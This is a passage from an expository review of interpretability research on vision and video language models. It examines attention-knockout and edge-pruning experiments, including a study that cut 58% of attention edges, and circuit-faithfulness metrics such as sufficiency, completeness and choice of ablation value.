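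When they told the model to reason step by step first, the same cut to the reply did lower accuracy. On one set of 50 scenes, blocking the image from the start of the reply lowered accuracy by 24 or 28 percentage points, depending on technical settings of the run. The loss was about two thirds as large when the block began after 32 tokens of the reply as when it began after one, and it was small when the block began after 64. There was no loss when the prompt contained the instruction to reason but the model had to answer immediately, so the instruction alone was not enough to cause it. The same contrast appeared when the model counted objects in real photographs. An edge can therefore look dispensable or important in the same model depending on how the model is asked to answer.

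The loss also depends on what else is in the prompt. It disappeared when Osaka and colleagues added a written list of the objects with their colours, shapes and locations, but not when the list left out the colours.

Another of their experiments comes close to showing relays at work. The model had already answered one question about a scene correctly, and the follow-up question required colours that this answer had not mentioned. Osaka and colleagues took the first 64 tokens of the model's reasoning about the follow-up and had it process that fixed text again, with attention from the question to the image either allowed or blocked. They then blocked attention to the image from token 65 onwards. When the text came from a run with normal image access, this late block lowered accuracy from 87% to 81% if the question had been able to attend to the image, and from 80% to 66% if it had not. The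 loss was 8 percentage points larger when the question had been blocked (95% interval 1 to 15). The visible text was identical, so the difference must come from internal states that already held information from the image, but the experiment can't identify which ones.

### How many layers to block

If a head in layer 10 normally reads the colour of the bus but another in layer 12 can also read it, blocking layer 10 alone may not change the answer, and researchers could miss the route through layer 10. Blocking layers 8 to 14 would stop both heads, but the result would not show which layer the model normally uses.

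Zhang and colleagues compared the effects of blocking attention across windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11 and 15 layers on questions about attributes. The same routes appeared at every size, including two separate transfers from the image to the question's words. As the windows widened, the drops grew larger and the two transfers gradually merged into one. This is reasonable evidence that the routes are not an artefact of the nine-layer window, though it covers one model and one kind of question.

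The window limits how precisely anyone can locate a route, so the curves in these studies are best read as moving averages. With a nine-layer window, the result plotted at layer 10 comes from blocking layers 6 to 14, and the result at layer 4 comes from blocking layers 0 to 8, so the two tests share three layers. Suharitdamrong and colleagues used a seven-layer window, which extends three layers to either side of the plotted layer.

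A different design blocks attention to the image from a chosen layer to the last, so that no later layer can make up for the cut by attending to the image again. Kaduri and colleagues found that blocking from layer 40 onwards hardly affected InternVL2-76B's descriptions. The F1 score rose steeply as they moved the start of the block from layer 20 to layer 40. When they allowed access to the image only in layers 20 to 40, about a quarter of the total, the score was between 0.75 and 0.81, about the highest the model reaches.

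Suharitdamrong and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on four-way multiple-choice questions about videos with sound. Blocking attention from all text tokens to the video and audio tokens from layer 31 to the end changed accuracy from 42.24% to 42.52%. They also tried the harsher step of deleting the video and audio tokens at layer 26 and most of the question's tokens at layer 29. Accuracy on questions about what someone said went from 50.25% to 49.75%. By those layers, the remaining tokens evidently held enough information for the model to answer about as well as before.

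Zhang and colleagues found their largest drop in the early layers, where Kaduri and colleagues found only a marginal contribution. This apparent disagreement may be partly due to the models. The early drop was much smaller in LLaVA-1.5-7B than in the 13B version, and Kaduri and colleagues repeated their tests in the 7B model. They found that most of the transfer in that model took place in layers 4 to 20, so a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 overlaps with that range in layers 4 to 8. The two groups also used different measures. The probability of one word can fall by 60% while a description still mentions most of the same objects.

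### A model in an unfamiliar state

In all of these experiments, blocking edges could make the answer worse even if the blocked tokens held nothing useful. During training, every position could attend to every earlier one. A mask that removes hundreds of edges at once produces internal states that never occurred in training, and later layers may handle those states badly.

Some of the results do look like this. The repeated apologies from InternVL2-76B are more like a malfunction than a description with the visual details missing. In the follow-up counting task, Osaka and colleagues found that many replies under knockout failed in the same way, for example by answering "0", and they warn against using the size of that loss to measure how much information was left. Abhinandan and colleagues tried a wider cut that also blocked the relay tokens. With the question first, this cut lowered accuracy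 by 0.204. If the starting point was again 0.576, accuracy fell to about 0.37, which is worse than guessing. Withholding the picture shouldn't push accuracy below chance. They report that the wider cut behaved less cleanly and treat it only as supporting evidence.

One of several replies is that the drops peak at certain layers as the window slides through the model. If any large mask did general damage, the drops should be about the same everywhere, but Zhang and colleagues found them in the same few layers for six kinds of question. This rules out uniform damage, but some layers could still be more fragile than others, since the early layers feed everything that follows.

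Blocking a large number of attention edges from a late layer through the final layer leaves accuracy almost unchanged, so an unfamiliar mask is not harmful in itself, at least in late layers.

Matched controls are more direct. Abhinandan and colleagues blocked random text of the same size as the question, and accuracy changed by no more than 0.008. But equal numbers of tokens can receive different shares of attention. If the random text received little attention, blocking it hardly amplified the other inputs, and the control was milder than blocking the question. A stricter control would match the total attention weight removed.

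The most convincing reply comes from Osaka and colleagues, who changed the image information available to the model instead of blocking it. Partway through the model's reasoning, they replaced the stored keys and values at the image positions with those from a second image, which showed the same scene with some objects recoloured so that the correct count was different. Before the model had written down the colours it needed, the swap moved its answers towards the count in the second image. General disruption would make answers worse without pushing them towards one particular wrong number. After the model had written down the colours, the swap caused no such shift, and knockout stopped causing a measurable loss at the same stage. As a check, they swapped in the original image's own keys and values, which reproduced the original text token for token. Recolouring objects irrelevant to the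 question had no clear effect on accuracy.

Circuit researchers often prefer this kind of replacement for the same reason. But Osaka and colleagues showed the swap result for only one model and one synthetic task, and they still list the unfamiliar mask on the question's positions as a limitation.

### What a drop, or no drop, allows one to conclude

When a knockout lowers the answer's probability and a matched control does not, it is reasonable to conclude that the direct read in those layers contributed to the answer on those inputs. The drop alone does not show what the read carried, and its size does not measure how much of the information normally goes that way, since relays can make the drop smaller and disturbance can make it larger. Zhang et al. and Suharitdamrong et al. used only questions the model had answered correctly, so their averages leave out any cases in which a cut would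 have turned a wrong answer into a right one.

Unchanged accuracy supports a weaker conclusion than a drop does. Suharitdamrong and colleagues interpret a change near zero as showing that the pathway is not necessary, which is right in the narrow sense that the model can do without it while everything else is in place. Osaka and colleagues are more careful, noting that individual answers may change in both directions while the total stays the same, and that other pathways may compensate. Unchanged accuracy therefore does not show that the image information was absent or unused.

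Blocking several edges together can also remove an answer even when blocking each one alone is harmless. Suppose the words "colour" and "bus" each pick up the bus's colour from the image, and the last position needs it from only one of them. Blocking either word's attention to the image will change nothing, but blocking both will remove the answer. A researcher who tested each edge separately would therefore be wrong to conclude that the model needed none of the edges whose removal was harmless.

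Pruning avoids this mistake because it cuts all the unwanted edges at the same time. Any image information at the last position of a pruned model must have travelled along retained edges, since only attention moves information between positions. In that limited sense, premise 1 holds for pruning. But the cut edges may have carried some of the same information before pruning, and the softmax redistributes their weight to the remaining edges. If a position loses edges that held half of its attention, the remaining edges get twice their normal weight, so they contribute more in the pruned model than in the intact one.

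## The video-model experiment that cut 58% of attention edges

The pruning experiment comes at the end of a longer study in which Kim and colleagues used attention knockout to find where blocking a group of edges harms a video model's answers.

They made their main model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT, by training an image model further on 874,000 examples of video tasks, such as captioning and answering questions. They trained a 13B version and a smaller model, Mini-InternVL-4B, in much the same way, and used a fourth, VideoLLaMA3-7B, as its developers released it.

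Most of the questions came from TVBench, a multiple-choice benchmark designed so that a model can't answer from a single frame. One of its ten tasks, Action Antonym, offers two opposite actions, such as putting on a jacket and taking it off. *Lost in Time* (2024), which introduced TVBench, reports that GPT-4o scored 33.8% on the benchmark from the text alone, while guessing gives 33.3%. On an older benchmark, MVBench, it scored 7.5 points above chance without seeing the video. A model that does well on TVBench is therefore very probably using the video, which makes the benchmark a good choice for this experiment.

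### From knockouts to a map

The knockouts suggested three stages. In the first, video tokens exchange information across frames. Kim and colleagues tested this on questions the 7B model had answered correctly, by stopping its video tokens from attending to earlier frames in the first 16 layers. Accuracy fell by 18% on scene transitions and by 61% on counting moving objects. In one example, the model had described a person standing up, but after the knockout it described the person sitting down. The image model they had started from was mostly unaffected by this kind of knockout, so they concluded that training on videos had created this stage.

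In the second stage, information moves from the video to the question's words. In the third, it moves from those words to the last position. Blocking attention from the last position directly to the video did little harm, which agrees with what Zhang and colleagues had found for still images.

They turned these results into a mask with a simple rule:

1. Take the knockout results for one task, Action Antonym, using only questions the model answered correctly.
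2. Divide the layers into intervals of five, and average the fall in the answer's probability over each interval.
3. For each of the three kinds of connection, keep the intervals where the average fall is more than 5%.

The table shows the layers this rule kept.

| Model | Layers in total | Between frames | Video to question | Question to last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT | 32 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–25 |
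| LLaVA-NeXT-13B-Video-FT | 40 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 16–30 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B-Video-FT | 32 | 6–15 | 6–20 | 11–30 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 28 | 1–15 | 6–20 | 21–28 |

Kim and colleagues switched off some connections in every layer, regardless of the knockout results. The last position could never attend to the video or to itself, so in the 7B model it could attend to almost nothing before layer 16, except perhaps text that came before the video. They also describe blocking everything that flows into the video tokens after layer 20 and into the question's words after layer 25, because the pruned model no longer uses those tokens.

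The boundaries of these ranges are less precise than they look. Each knockout covered nine layers, so the average for layers 6 to 10 comes from knockouts that together spanned layers 2 to 14. The ranges also depend heavily on the 5% threshold. In the 7B model, blocking attention between frames in layers 1 to 5 lowered the answer's probability by 4.2%, so those layers were excluded, while layers 16 to 20 of the path from video to question were kept because blocking them lowered it by 5.6%. With a 4% threshold, the mask would have kept another 2.9 million edges between frames, and the share of edges cut would have been at most 47% instead of 58%.

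### The scores

Kim and colleagues tested each model intact, pruned to only the edges in the map, and with the same number of edges cut at random. They used TVBench and TOMATO, another benchmark of reasoning about time in videos. Scores are percentages of questions answered correctly.

| Model | Edges kept | TVBench: intact | TVBench: pruned | TVBench: random | TOMATO: intact | TOMATO: pruned | TOMATO: random |
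|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B-Video-FT | 42% | 51.5 | 51.2 | 40.1 | 30.2 | 29.2 | 23.1 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B-Video-FT | 37% | 55.1 | 54.6 | 41.5 | 27.2 | 27.4 | 23.8 |
| Mini-InternVL-4B-Video-FT | 40% | 56.0 | 56.0 | 41.0 | 32.2 | 31.2 | 25.9 |
| VideoLLaMA3-7B | 58% | 55.2 | 57.2 | 22.2 | 28.0 | 28.7 | 13.9 |

The pruned models did about as well as the intact ones everywhere, losing at most one percentage point. On TVBench, the intact 7B model scored 18.2 points above chance, the pruned version 17.9 and the randomly cut version 6.8, so the pruned model kept nearly all of its advantage over guessing.

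The paper reports that the 13B model keeps 37% of its edges, but the counts it gives, 14.3 million out of 32.2 million, work out to 44%. The 37% is probably correct. The 13B model keeps the two largest groups of edges in the same layers as the 7B model does, so it should keep only about a million more edges than the 7B model's 10.8 million. That would be roughly 12 million, or 37%.

VideoLLaMA3 answered 57.2% of TVBench questions correctly after pruning, up from 55.2% before. The paper gives one score per condition without a margin of error, so the gain might not appear on another set of questions. But the model must have answered some of these questions correctly that it had got wrong before, so the removed edges had been affecting its answers, even if unhelpfully. VideoLLaMA3 kept 58% of its edges and lost 42%, the reverse of the 7B model's proportions.

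One of TVBench's ten tasks, Action Antonym, was also used to choose the layers for the mask, so TVBench isn't a fully independent test. TOMATO wasn't used to choose the layers, and the results on it are much the same.

### The checks

Kim and colleagues also tested the 7B model's mask on three types of question from LongVideoBench, which uses longer videos. Average accuracy went from 46.1% to 45.5%. Accuracy rose from 52.9% to 54.0% on one type and fell by 1.5 and 1.2 points on the other two. They didn't report a random control for this test.

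This is a useful test of whether the mask transfers to other videos, but possibly an easier one. In knockouts on LongVideoBench with VideoLLaMA3, blocking the connections between frames, or from the video to the question, did less harm than on short videos. The researchers suggest that the questions contain more description, so the model relies more on the text. If so, cutting visual connections affects accuracy less on these questions.

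The paper also tested knockout windows of 1, 5, 9 and 13 layers. Blocking a single layer had little effect, while the wider windows all caused marked drops. The paper reasonably concludes that the choice of nine layers didn't create the pattern. It attributes the weak effect of the single-layer window to information getting around the block through other layers.

They then tested whether information could get around a block that covered only some layers. Starting from the first layer, they blocked attention between frames in more and more layers until they had covered all 32, then did the same backwards from the last layer. Accuracy changed little unless the block extended into the early and middle layers. Blocking the whole second half lowered accuracy by between 0.5% and 1.7% on the five tasks. This is strong evidence that, on these tasks, the 7B model can do without attention between frames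 in its later layers.

The remaining check examined the 7B model's mistakes on questions about the direction in which an object moves. The researchers traced the probability of the wrong answer the model had given. In some cases, faulty information from attention between frames had made the model confident in the wrong option. In others, the model had relied on what single frames showed. The later routes, from video to question and from question to last position, looked much as they did when the model was right. The researchers conclude that these errors mostly arise in the first stage.

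The analysis of mistakes partly addresses the worry that a map based only on correct answers describes a special case. But it covers only one task in one model, and only the intact model's mistakes. Kim and colleagues don't report whether the pruned model makes the same mistakes.

### Where the cut edges are

Whether the 58% figure measures how narrow the pathway is depends on which kinds of edge make up the total. The paper doesn't give that breakdown, so the numbers that follow are calculated from its published settings.

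The 7B model has 25.7 million edges over 32 layers, or about 803,000 per layer. That corresponds to a sequence of about 1,267 tokens, of which 1,152 come from the video. By the same count as in the earlier example with 100 text tokens, about 83% of the edges join two video tokens. Most of these connect different frames. Eight frames form 28 pairs, and each pair contributes 144 × 144 edges:

28 × 144 × 144 = 580,608 edges between frames per layer

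The mask keeps these in ten layers and removes them in the other 22.

| | All edges | Kept | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between frames | 18.6 million | 5.8 million | 12.8 million |
| All others | 7.1 million | 5.0 million | 2.1 million |
| Total | 25.7 million | 10.8 million | 14.9 million |

Edges between frames therefore make up about 86% of everything removed. The remaining 2.1 million seem to be mostly connections from the video to the question outside layers 6 to 20. (A strict reading of the written rule, which also blocks attention within frames after layer 20, would remove more edges than the paper's total allows. The published counts fit better if tokens in the same frame can attend to each other in every layer.)

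About half of the cut edges could not have affected the pruned model's answer. The mask stops tokens outside the video from attending to video tokens after layer 20, so information that video tokens exchange in layer 20 or later can't reach the answer. The 7.5 million edges between frames in those 13 layers therefore make no difference to the answer, whether or not the mask cuts them.

By contrast, the edges most informative about the route to the answer are a very small share of the total. The last position has 36,864 possible edges to the video across all 32 layers, or 0.14% of the total, and it retains roughly a thousand edges to the question. A mask could let the last position read the whole video in every layer, which would be quite a different route, and still cut 58% of the edges.

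The percentage also depends on the length of the input. Removing the edges between frames in the same 22 layers would by itself cut about 62% of all edges with 24 frames, compared with 50% with eight. The layers in the map and the claim about how the model works would stay the same.

The 58% figure is mainly due to videos having many tokens that can stop attending to other frames in all but ten layers. It is a poor measure of how specific the retained pathway is, and the layer ranges describe the finding much better.

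The mask is also coarser than the account it is meant to support. The knockouts suggested that most of the information that reaches the last position comes from the words of the correct option. For questions about movement, the information seemed to pass through other words in the question first. But the mask treats every word of the question alike, so it would preserve accuracy just as well if those details were wrong.

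### What the random control compares

The models with randomly blocked attention edges did much worse than the pruned ones, and Kim and colleagues take this as evidence that their analysis is valid. As they describe it, the random control blocked the same proportion of edges as the pruning, but didn't match the types of edges or the layers they were in.

If every edge is equally likely to be cut, the control removes about 58% of each kind of edge in each layer. It loses about 3.4 million of the 5.8 million edges between frames in layers 6 to 15, all of which the pruned model keeps. It also loses more than half of the last position's edges to the question in layers 16 to 25. The knockouts had already shown that cutting edges in these places is harmful. The control keeps millions of edges between frames in late layers, but the model hardly needs them. The pruned model should therefore be expected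 to do better than the control, since its mask avoids the cuts already known to be harmful.

The random mask may also push the model further from its normal operation. The effective-pathway mask makes large, regular cuts. Outside the ten retained layers, the model processes each frame separately, which is fairly close to how the original image model handled a single picture. The random mask removes a different arbitrary set of edges from each position, and it cuts many positions off from the opening token, a common attention sink.

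The VideoLLaMA3 result suggests that this is a real problem. Its randomly cut version scored 22.2% on TVBench, well below chance, whether chance is 33.3% or the 31.5% that *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) gives for the same benchmark. A model that had only lost access to the video would still guess about a third of the answers correctly, so this one must have failed in some other way, perhaps by not producing a valid option. The 35-point gap between 57.2% and 22.2% therefore partly measures how badly the random mask disrupts the model.

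A better control would be matched by type. It would sort the edges into kinds and keep the same number of each kind as the map does, but in layers chosen at random. For the 7B model, each random mask would keep

- edges between frames in ten layers
- edges from video to question in fifteen layers
- edges from question to last position in ten layers

and would treat all other edges exactly as the map does. (The choice of layers is the only thing left to randomise. Within any one layer, the map keeps either all the edges of one of these kinds or none.) The sorting is easy to do. *An Empirical Study on How Video-LLMs Answer Video Questions* (2025) already divides attention in video models into connections from video to language, between frames and within frames, and blocks each separately.

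Many of these random masks would fail simply because they put the stages in the wrong order. For example, if the last position reads from the question only in layers 1 to 10, and the question reads from the video only in layers 15 to 29, no visual information can reach the answer. The informative comparisons are with masks that keep the stages in a workable order but move them, say, five layers earlier or later. If accuracy stayed near 51% for most of these, the experiment would show only that the model needs some connections of each kind in roughly the right order. If accuracy fell towards 40%, that would be good evidence that the map has the right layers.

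Kim and colleagues made one comparison of this sort, although they don't present it as a control. They blocked attention between frames in either the first or the second half of the layers, removing about 9.3 million edges each time. Accuracy fell by 18% to 61% when they blocked the first half, and by less than 2% when they blocked the second. Location therefore clearly matters for attention between frames, at least at the level of early versus late layers, and the random control adds little to that. The other two stages have no equivalent comparison, so the evidence that location matters there comes from the knockout curves.

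### What the scores support

The experiment shows that these models can answer multiple-choice questions about as well as usual when the last position never attends directly to the video. They can also maintain this accuracy when frames exchange information only in the early and middle layers. GPT-4o scored close to chance on TVBench when given only the text, so the pruned models must be getting visual information through the remaining edges.

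Kim and colleagues chose the layers using a single task with two options per question, but accuracy stayed up when they applied the mask to other tasks and two other benchmarks. If the map had left out something essential for counting objects or following a change of scene, the scores should have fallen. The same procedure worked in four models, two of which have different language models from the LLaVA pair.

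Together with the knockouts, the pruning result shows more than that the retained routes are sufficient. Blocking those routes lowers performance, while keeping them and cutting most of the others lowers it very little. The intact models therefore very likely make some use of the retained routes. They may also make important use of the others, since similar scores can come from different answers and the pruned model may rely on its remaining edges more heavily than before.

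The paper's claim that the retained pathways "suffice" for accurate answers fits the evidence for multiple-choice questions. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues write that 58% of the edges "are prunable", which is also fair for these benchmarks, but they call the remaining edges "the critical pathways". "Critical" suggests that the pathways are necessary, and the evidence for that has to come from the knockouts. In the slides, they also propose regularising these pathways during training so that models don't learn shortcuts. That proposal assumes the map describes what an ordinary model does, because penalising the wrong routes could damage a method that was working.

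### Questions without options

All the pruning scores come from multiple-choice questions, in which the prompt already contains the right answer. For three of the TVBench tasks, Kim and colleagues also removed the options and had the intact 7B model complete sentences such as "The gray cube moves to the".

When the questions had no answer options, blocking attention between frames in the early and middle layers still lowered the answer's probability considerably. Some visual information still went through the question's words, and some now went straight from the video to the last position. The researchers conclude that video and language are then combined at the last position, instead of at the words of the correct option.

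The pruning mask switches off that direct route in every layer. When the prompt includes the answer options, this barely lowers accuracy. Without the options, the model's behaviour suggests that the same cut would do harm, although nobody has reported the pruned model's score on open-ended questions. Longer answers also extend the route, because each word the model generates joins the sequence, and later words can attend to both it and the video.

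*CircuitProbe* (2025) also points to a direct route. It blocked attention to the position that produces the answer in LLaVA-NeXT models, and reports that in the middle and late layers this position takes in detailed evidence about objects. These models are from the same family as the two larger ones Kim and colleagues trained, so a difference in architecture is unlikely to be the whole explanation, and the form of the question may be part of it.

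The effect of blocking attention between frames also depends on what the question asks about. On another benchmark, Video-MME, Kim and colleagues found that this blocking clearly harmed the 7B model's recognition of actions but had a much smaller average effect on questions about spatial layout, many of which can be answered from a still scene.

It is therefore hard to say that these models use a single pathway. The same model uses one route to choose among written options and a partly different one to complete a sentence, and comparing frames matters less when one frame is enough. The multiple-choice map would be the wrong one for finding out why a model got an open-ended video description wrong, because it excludes the direct connection from video to answer. Adding that connection back would restore at most 36,864 edges, and the share of edges cut would still round to 58%.

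## What it takes for a retained subgraph to explain behaviour

The pruned video models answered benchmark questions about as well as the intact ones. Whether the edges they kept also explain the intact models' answers depends on what we require of an explanation. Most research on those requirements has been done on component circuits in text models. Its findings about particular circuits may not apply to attention edges, but its definitions do, because in both cases researchers switch off everything outside a chosen set and compare what remains with the full model.

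### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) sharpens the distinction between faithful and plausible explanations, which came from the debate over attention weights. A faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, while a plausible one convinces people. In the paper's example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation. A convincing explanation that misdescribes the program's reasoning may be the worst case, because the judge will believe it.

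The three-stage account of the video models is plausible because it is roughly how a person might describe doing the task: comparing frames, connecting them with the words of the question and then choosing an answer. By Jacovi and Goldberg's standard, this plausibility is not evidence of faithfulness.

They also advise against testing faithfulness with gold labels, the correct answers that people supply. An explanation should cover a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, and a test based on correct answers partly measures what people think the model should do. Benchmark accuracy has this problem because it measures how well a pruned model does the task, but not how closely it follows the full model, including its mistakes.

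Jacovi and Goldberg found that many tests of faithfulness rely on a rarely stated assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Premise 3 of the pruning inference is one half of this assumption. Jacovi and Goldberg leave the assumption's merits for later discussion, but it fails in simple cases. One program can add 6 and 7 by counting up from 6 while another looks up the sum in a table, and both will answer 13.

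### The criteria from the indirect-object circuit

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, set out criteria that later circuit research has built on. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. They measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56 in the intact model.

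Their circuit has 26 heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from "John", and heads called name movers copy the remaining name to the output. When they disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. They also found heads that make the right name less likely, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.

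Sufficiency means that the circuit alone produces the behaviour. When Wang and colleagues ablated everything outside their circuit, the logit difference was within 0.46 of the full model's, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance. They call this faithfulness, as do most circuit researchers. Their definition is narrower than Jacovi and Goldberg's because it compares the outputs of the circuit and the model, not their reasoning.

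Completeness means that the circuit includes everything that contributes. Wang and colleagues test it by damaging the circuit and the full model in the same way and checking that they still behave alike. If *m* is the logit difference, *C* the circuit and *M* the full model, then for every set *K* of parts of the circuit

| m(C without K) − m(M without K) |

should be small. If *K* is the whole circuit, the formula becomes a test of necessity, since it asks whether the model without the circuit does as badly as a model with everything ablated.

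Minimality means that the circuit has no superfluous parts. For every part *v* of the circuit, there should be some set *K* of other parts such that removing *v* makes a large difference once *K* has been removed. Removing *K* first accounts for backups, which make no difference until something else fails.

The indirect-object circuit did reasonably well on these criteria. In the minimality test, every head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. Removing random sets of heads, or all heads of one type, affected the circuit and the model similarly. There are too many possible sets to test them all, but when Wang and colleagues searched for damaging ones, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. The circuit was therefore missing something, and they could not easily interpret these sets.

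They also tried a smaller circuit without the backup heads or the opposing heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, so it did at least as well on sufficiency as the fuller circuit. It did worse than the fuller circuit when they removed random sets of heads or whole types of head. A researcher who tested only sufficiency would have had no reason to include the backup and opposing heads.

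### The normalised score

Circuit researchers now usually report sufficiency as a fraction. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use

F = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here *m* is a measure of performance, normally the logit difference between the right answer and the answer to a counterfactual input. *M* is the full model, *C* is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. Suppose *m* is 4.0 for the full model, 3.4 for the circuit and 1.0 with everything ablated. Then F is (3.4 − 1.0)/(4.0 − 1.0), or 0.8. Dividing 3.4 by 4.0 would give 0.85, but that includes performance that remains even with every component ablated.

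An F of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the model's performance, and an F of 1 means it matches the model. F can also fall below 0 or rise above 1.

The formula also works with accuracy, but the result is less informative. Kim and colleagues didn't run the fully ablated model. If chance accuracy is used in its place, F on TVBench is 0.98 for the pruned 7B video model, 0.37 for the randomly cut version of that model, and 1.09 for the pruned VideoLLaMA3.

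Some researchers also calculate F for everything outside the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looks for circuits that score 1 when run alone, while the rest of the model scores 0 without them. The paper calls the second score completeness, although the score tests necessity. On subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B came close to both targets.

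### Three toy models with two routes

Small invented models show what these scores can miss. Suppose a model must say whether a bus is red or blue. Information from the image can reach the last position, where the model answers, by a direct route or by a question route through the question's words. Let *m* be the right colour's logit minus the wrong colour's. The model answers correctly when *m* is positive and guesses when it is 0. The table gives *m* for three such models.

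| Routes left on | Redundant routes (OR) | Joint routes (AND) | Opposing routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Direct only | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Question only | 1 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the two routes are redundant, either one alone is enough (F = 1), and blocking one has no effect while the other remains. A researcher who pruned the question route would find accuracy intact and name the direct route as the pathway, but pruning the direct route instead would give equally good evidence for the question route.

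When two routes are joint, the model needs both. For example, the direct route might carry the colours of all the patches while the question route carries the location of the bus. Each route alone has an F of 0, and blocking either one prevents the model from answering correctly. Knockout and pruning both give the correct result in this case.

In the model with opposing routes, the direct route adds 1.0 to the right answer and the question route subtracts 0.4. Keeping only the direct route gives

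F = (1.0 − 0) / (0.6 − 0) = 1.67

The answer is correct with or without the question route, because the logit difference is positive in both cases (0.6 and 1.0), so removing the route doesn't change accuracy here. It could change the answer on other pictures. If the bus is in shadow and the direct route adds only 0.3, the full model has a logit difference of −0.1 and names the wrong colour, while the pruned model has 0.3 and names the right one. An engineer who wanted to know why the full model makes this mistake would not find the cause in the retained subgraph.

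The redundant model can also work in two different ways. Let *a* be 1 when the direct route is on and 0 when it is off, and let *b* be the same for the question route. The logit difference could be

- max(*a*, *b*), where both routes always carry the colour and the model needs one of them
- *a* + (1 − *a*)*b*, where the question route contributes only when the direct route is off

Both formulas give the values in the table, so pruning and knockout cannot distinguish them if researchers look only at the answer. But under the second formula, the intact model never uses the question route, even though that route alone scores a perfect F of 1. A subgraph can therefore be sufficient for a task without the model using it.

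To separate the two cases, researchers have to measure what each route contributes while both are active. Wang and colleagues did something like this with path patching. They replaced only what a head sent directly to the output with its value from a sentence with other names, and left the other heads unchanged. This let them distinguish the regular name movers from the backups.

A circuit can omit a route even if it scores 1 alone and the rest of the model scores 0 without it. In the earlier case, the words "colour" and "bus" both pick up the bus's colour. Suppose that a single head passes it from either word to the last position. A circuit made up of "colour" and that head omits the route through "bus" but can still answer alone. The rest of the model cannot answer, because only that head could carry the colour from "bus" to the last position. The completeness test of Wang and colleagues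 would detect the omission, because when "colour" is removed from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails and the model still answers.

The video models could have the same structure, since in the pruned versions all information about the video reaches the last position through the question's words. Blocking the connection from those words to the last position harms performance no matter which earlier routes the full model uses.

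### What replaces a pruned part

When researchers remove a component or an edge, the later parts of the network still need an input. Suppose a head outputs 5 when the bus is red and 7 when it is blue. A later component subtracts 6 and treats a negative result as red and a positive one as blue. If a researcher ablates the head while the model is looking at a red bus, the later component could receive any of these:

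- Zero. The result is −6, a far stronger signal for red than any real bus produces.
- The mean, which is 6 if the colours are equally common. The result is 0, so the information about colour is gone but the head's usual level of output remains.
- The value from a counterfactual input, here a picture of a blue bus. The result is +1, which pushes the model towards "blue".
- A learned constant, which an optimiser chooses so that the ablation does as little harm as possible. In this case, it would be close to 6.

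Wang and colleagues replaced the outputs of removed components with their mean rather than with zeros, because later parts of a network may rely on a component's average output. They also found that zeros gave noisy results. Researchers who use the mean must choose which inputs to average over. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three different names, because averaging over the original sentences would have preserved the information that one name occurs twice, which the circuit is supposed to supply.

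Counterfactual values have the advantage that the component produces them on some input, but they also slightly change the model's task. A circuit tested against pictures of blue buses only has to carry what distinguishes red from blue. Li and Janson proposed learned constants in 2024 and prefer them because they don't depend on the example and do little damage.

Attention knockout uses none of these, but it implicitly replaces the content of the blocked tokens. Because the softmax rescales the remaining weights, masking is the same as replacing that content with the attention-weighted average content of the tokens still available. That average varies with the input and may contain the information the researcher meant to remove.

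### One circuit with many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, showed that a circuit's measured faithfulness depends heavily on how researchers intervene on the model. They identified six choices: the size of the units; whether to cut nodes, edges or whole paths; the replacement value; the token positions; whether the intervention destroys a signal or restores it; and whether it applies to the circuit or to everything else. In seven earlier studies, no two groups had made the same six choices.

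Miller and colleagues then retested the indirect-object circuit. Wang and colleagues had specified it as a set of edges but tested it by ablating nodes, and obtained their 87% with mean values at specific token positions. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores, with a median well over 100% at specific positions. Counterfactual values gave lower scores than means, although the difference was statistically significant only for nodes. Ablating at every token position also lowered the score. The same circuit could score above 100% or below 0%, depending on the method.

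The score also depended on the order of averaging. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4.0 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 89%. Calculating the percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Wang and colleagues divided the averages. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores, and that the circuit matched the model well on average but poorly on many individual sentences.

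Work with Tracr models suggests that measurement noise doesn't explain why an edge can seem unnecessary under one kind of replacement and essential under another. Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a small transformer, so researchers know the correct circuit in advance. One of these models calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x", and it uses the edge from the input to one attention head only to get each token's position. Positions are the same for every input, so the edge seems unnecessary when its value is replaced with a counterfactual one from another input, but essential when the replacement is zero, which removes the positions.

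Earlier researchers tested three automatic search methods that use counterfactual values, but judged them against the circuit needed when the rest of the model is set to zero. All three methods appeared to miss parts of that circuit. When Miller and colleagues matched the replacement value and type of cut between the searches and the reference circuit, all three recovered it perfectly. They concluded that a set of prompts doesn't define a best circuit until researchers also say how they will ablate the rest of the model. Zeros are better for finding whatever makes GPT-2 output a name at all, and means are better for finding how it picks the right name once it is going to output one.

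### What benchmarks now fix

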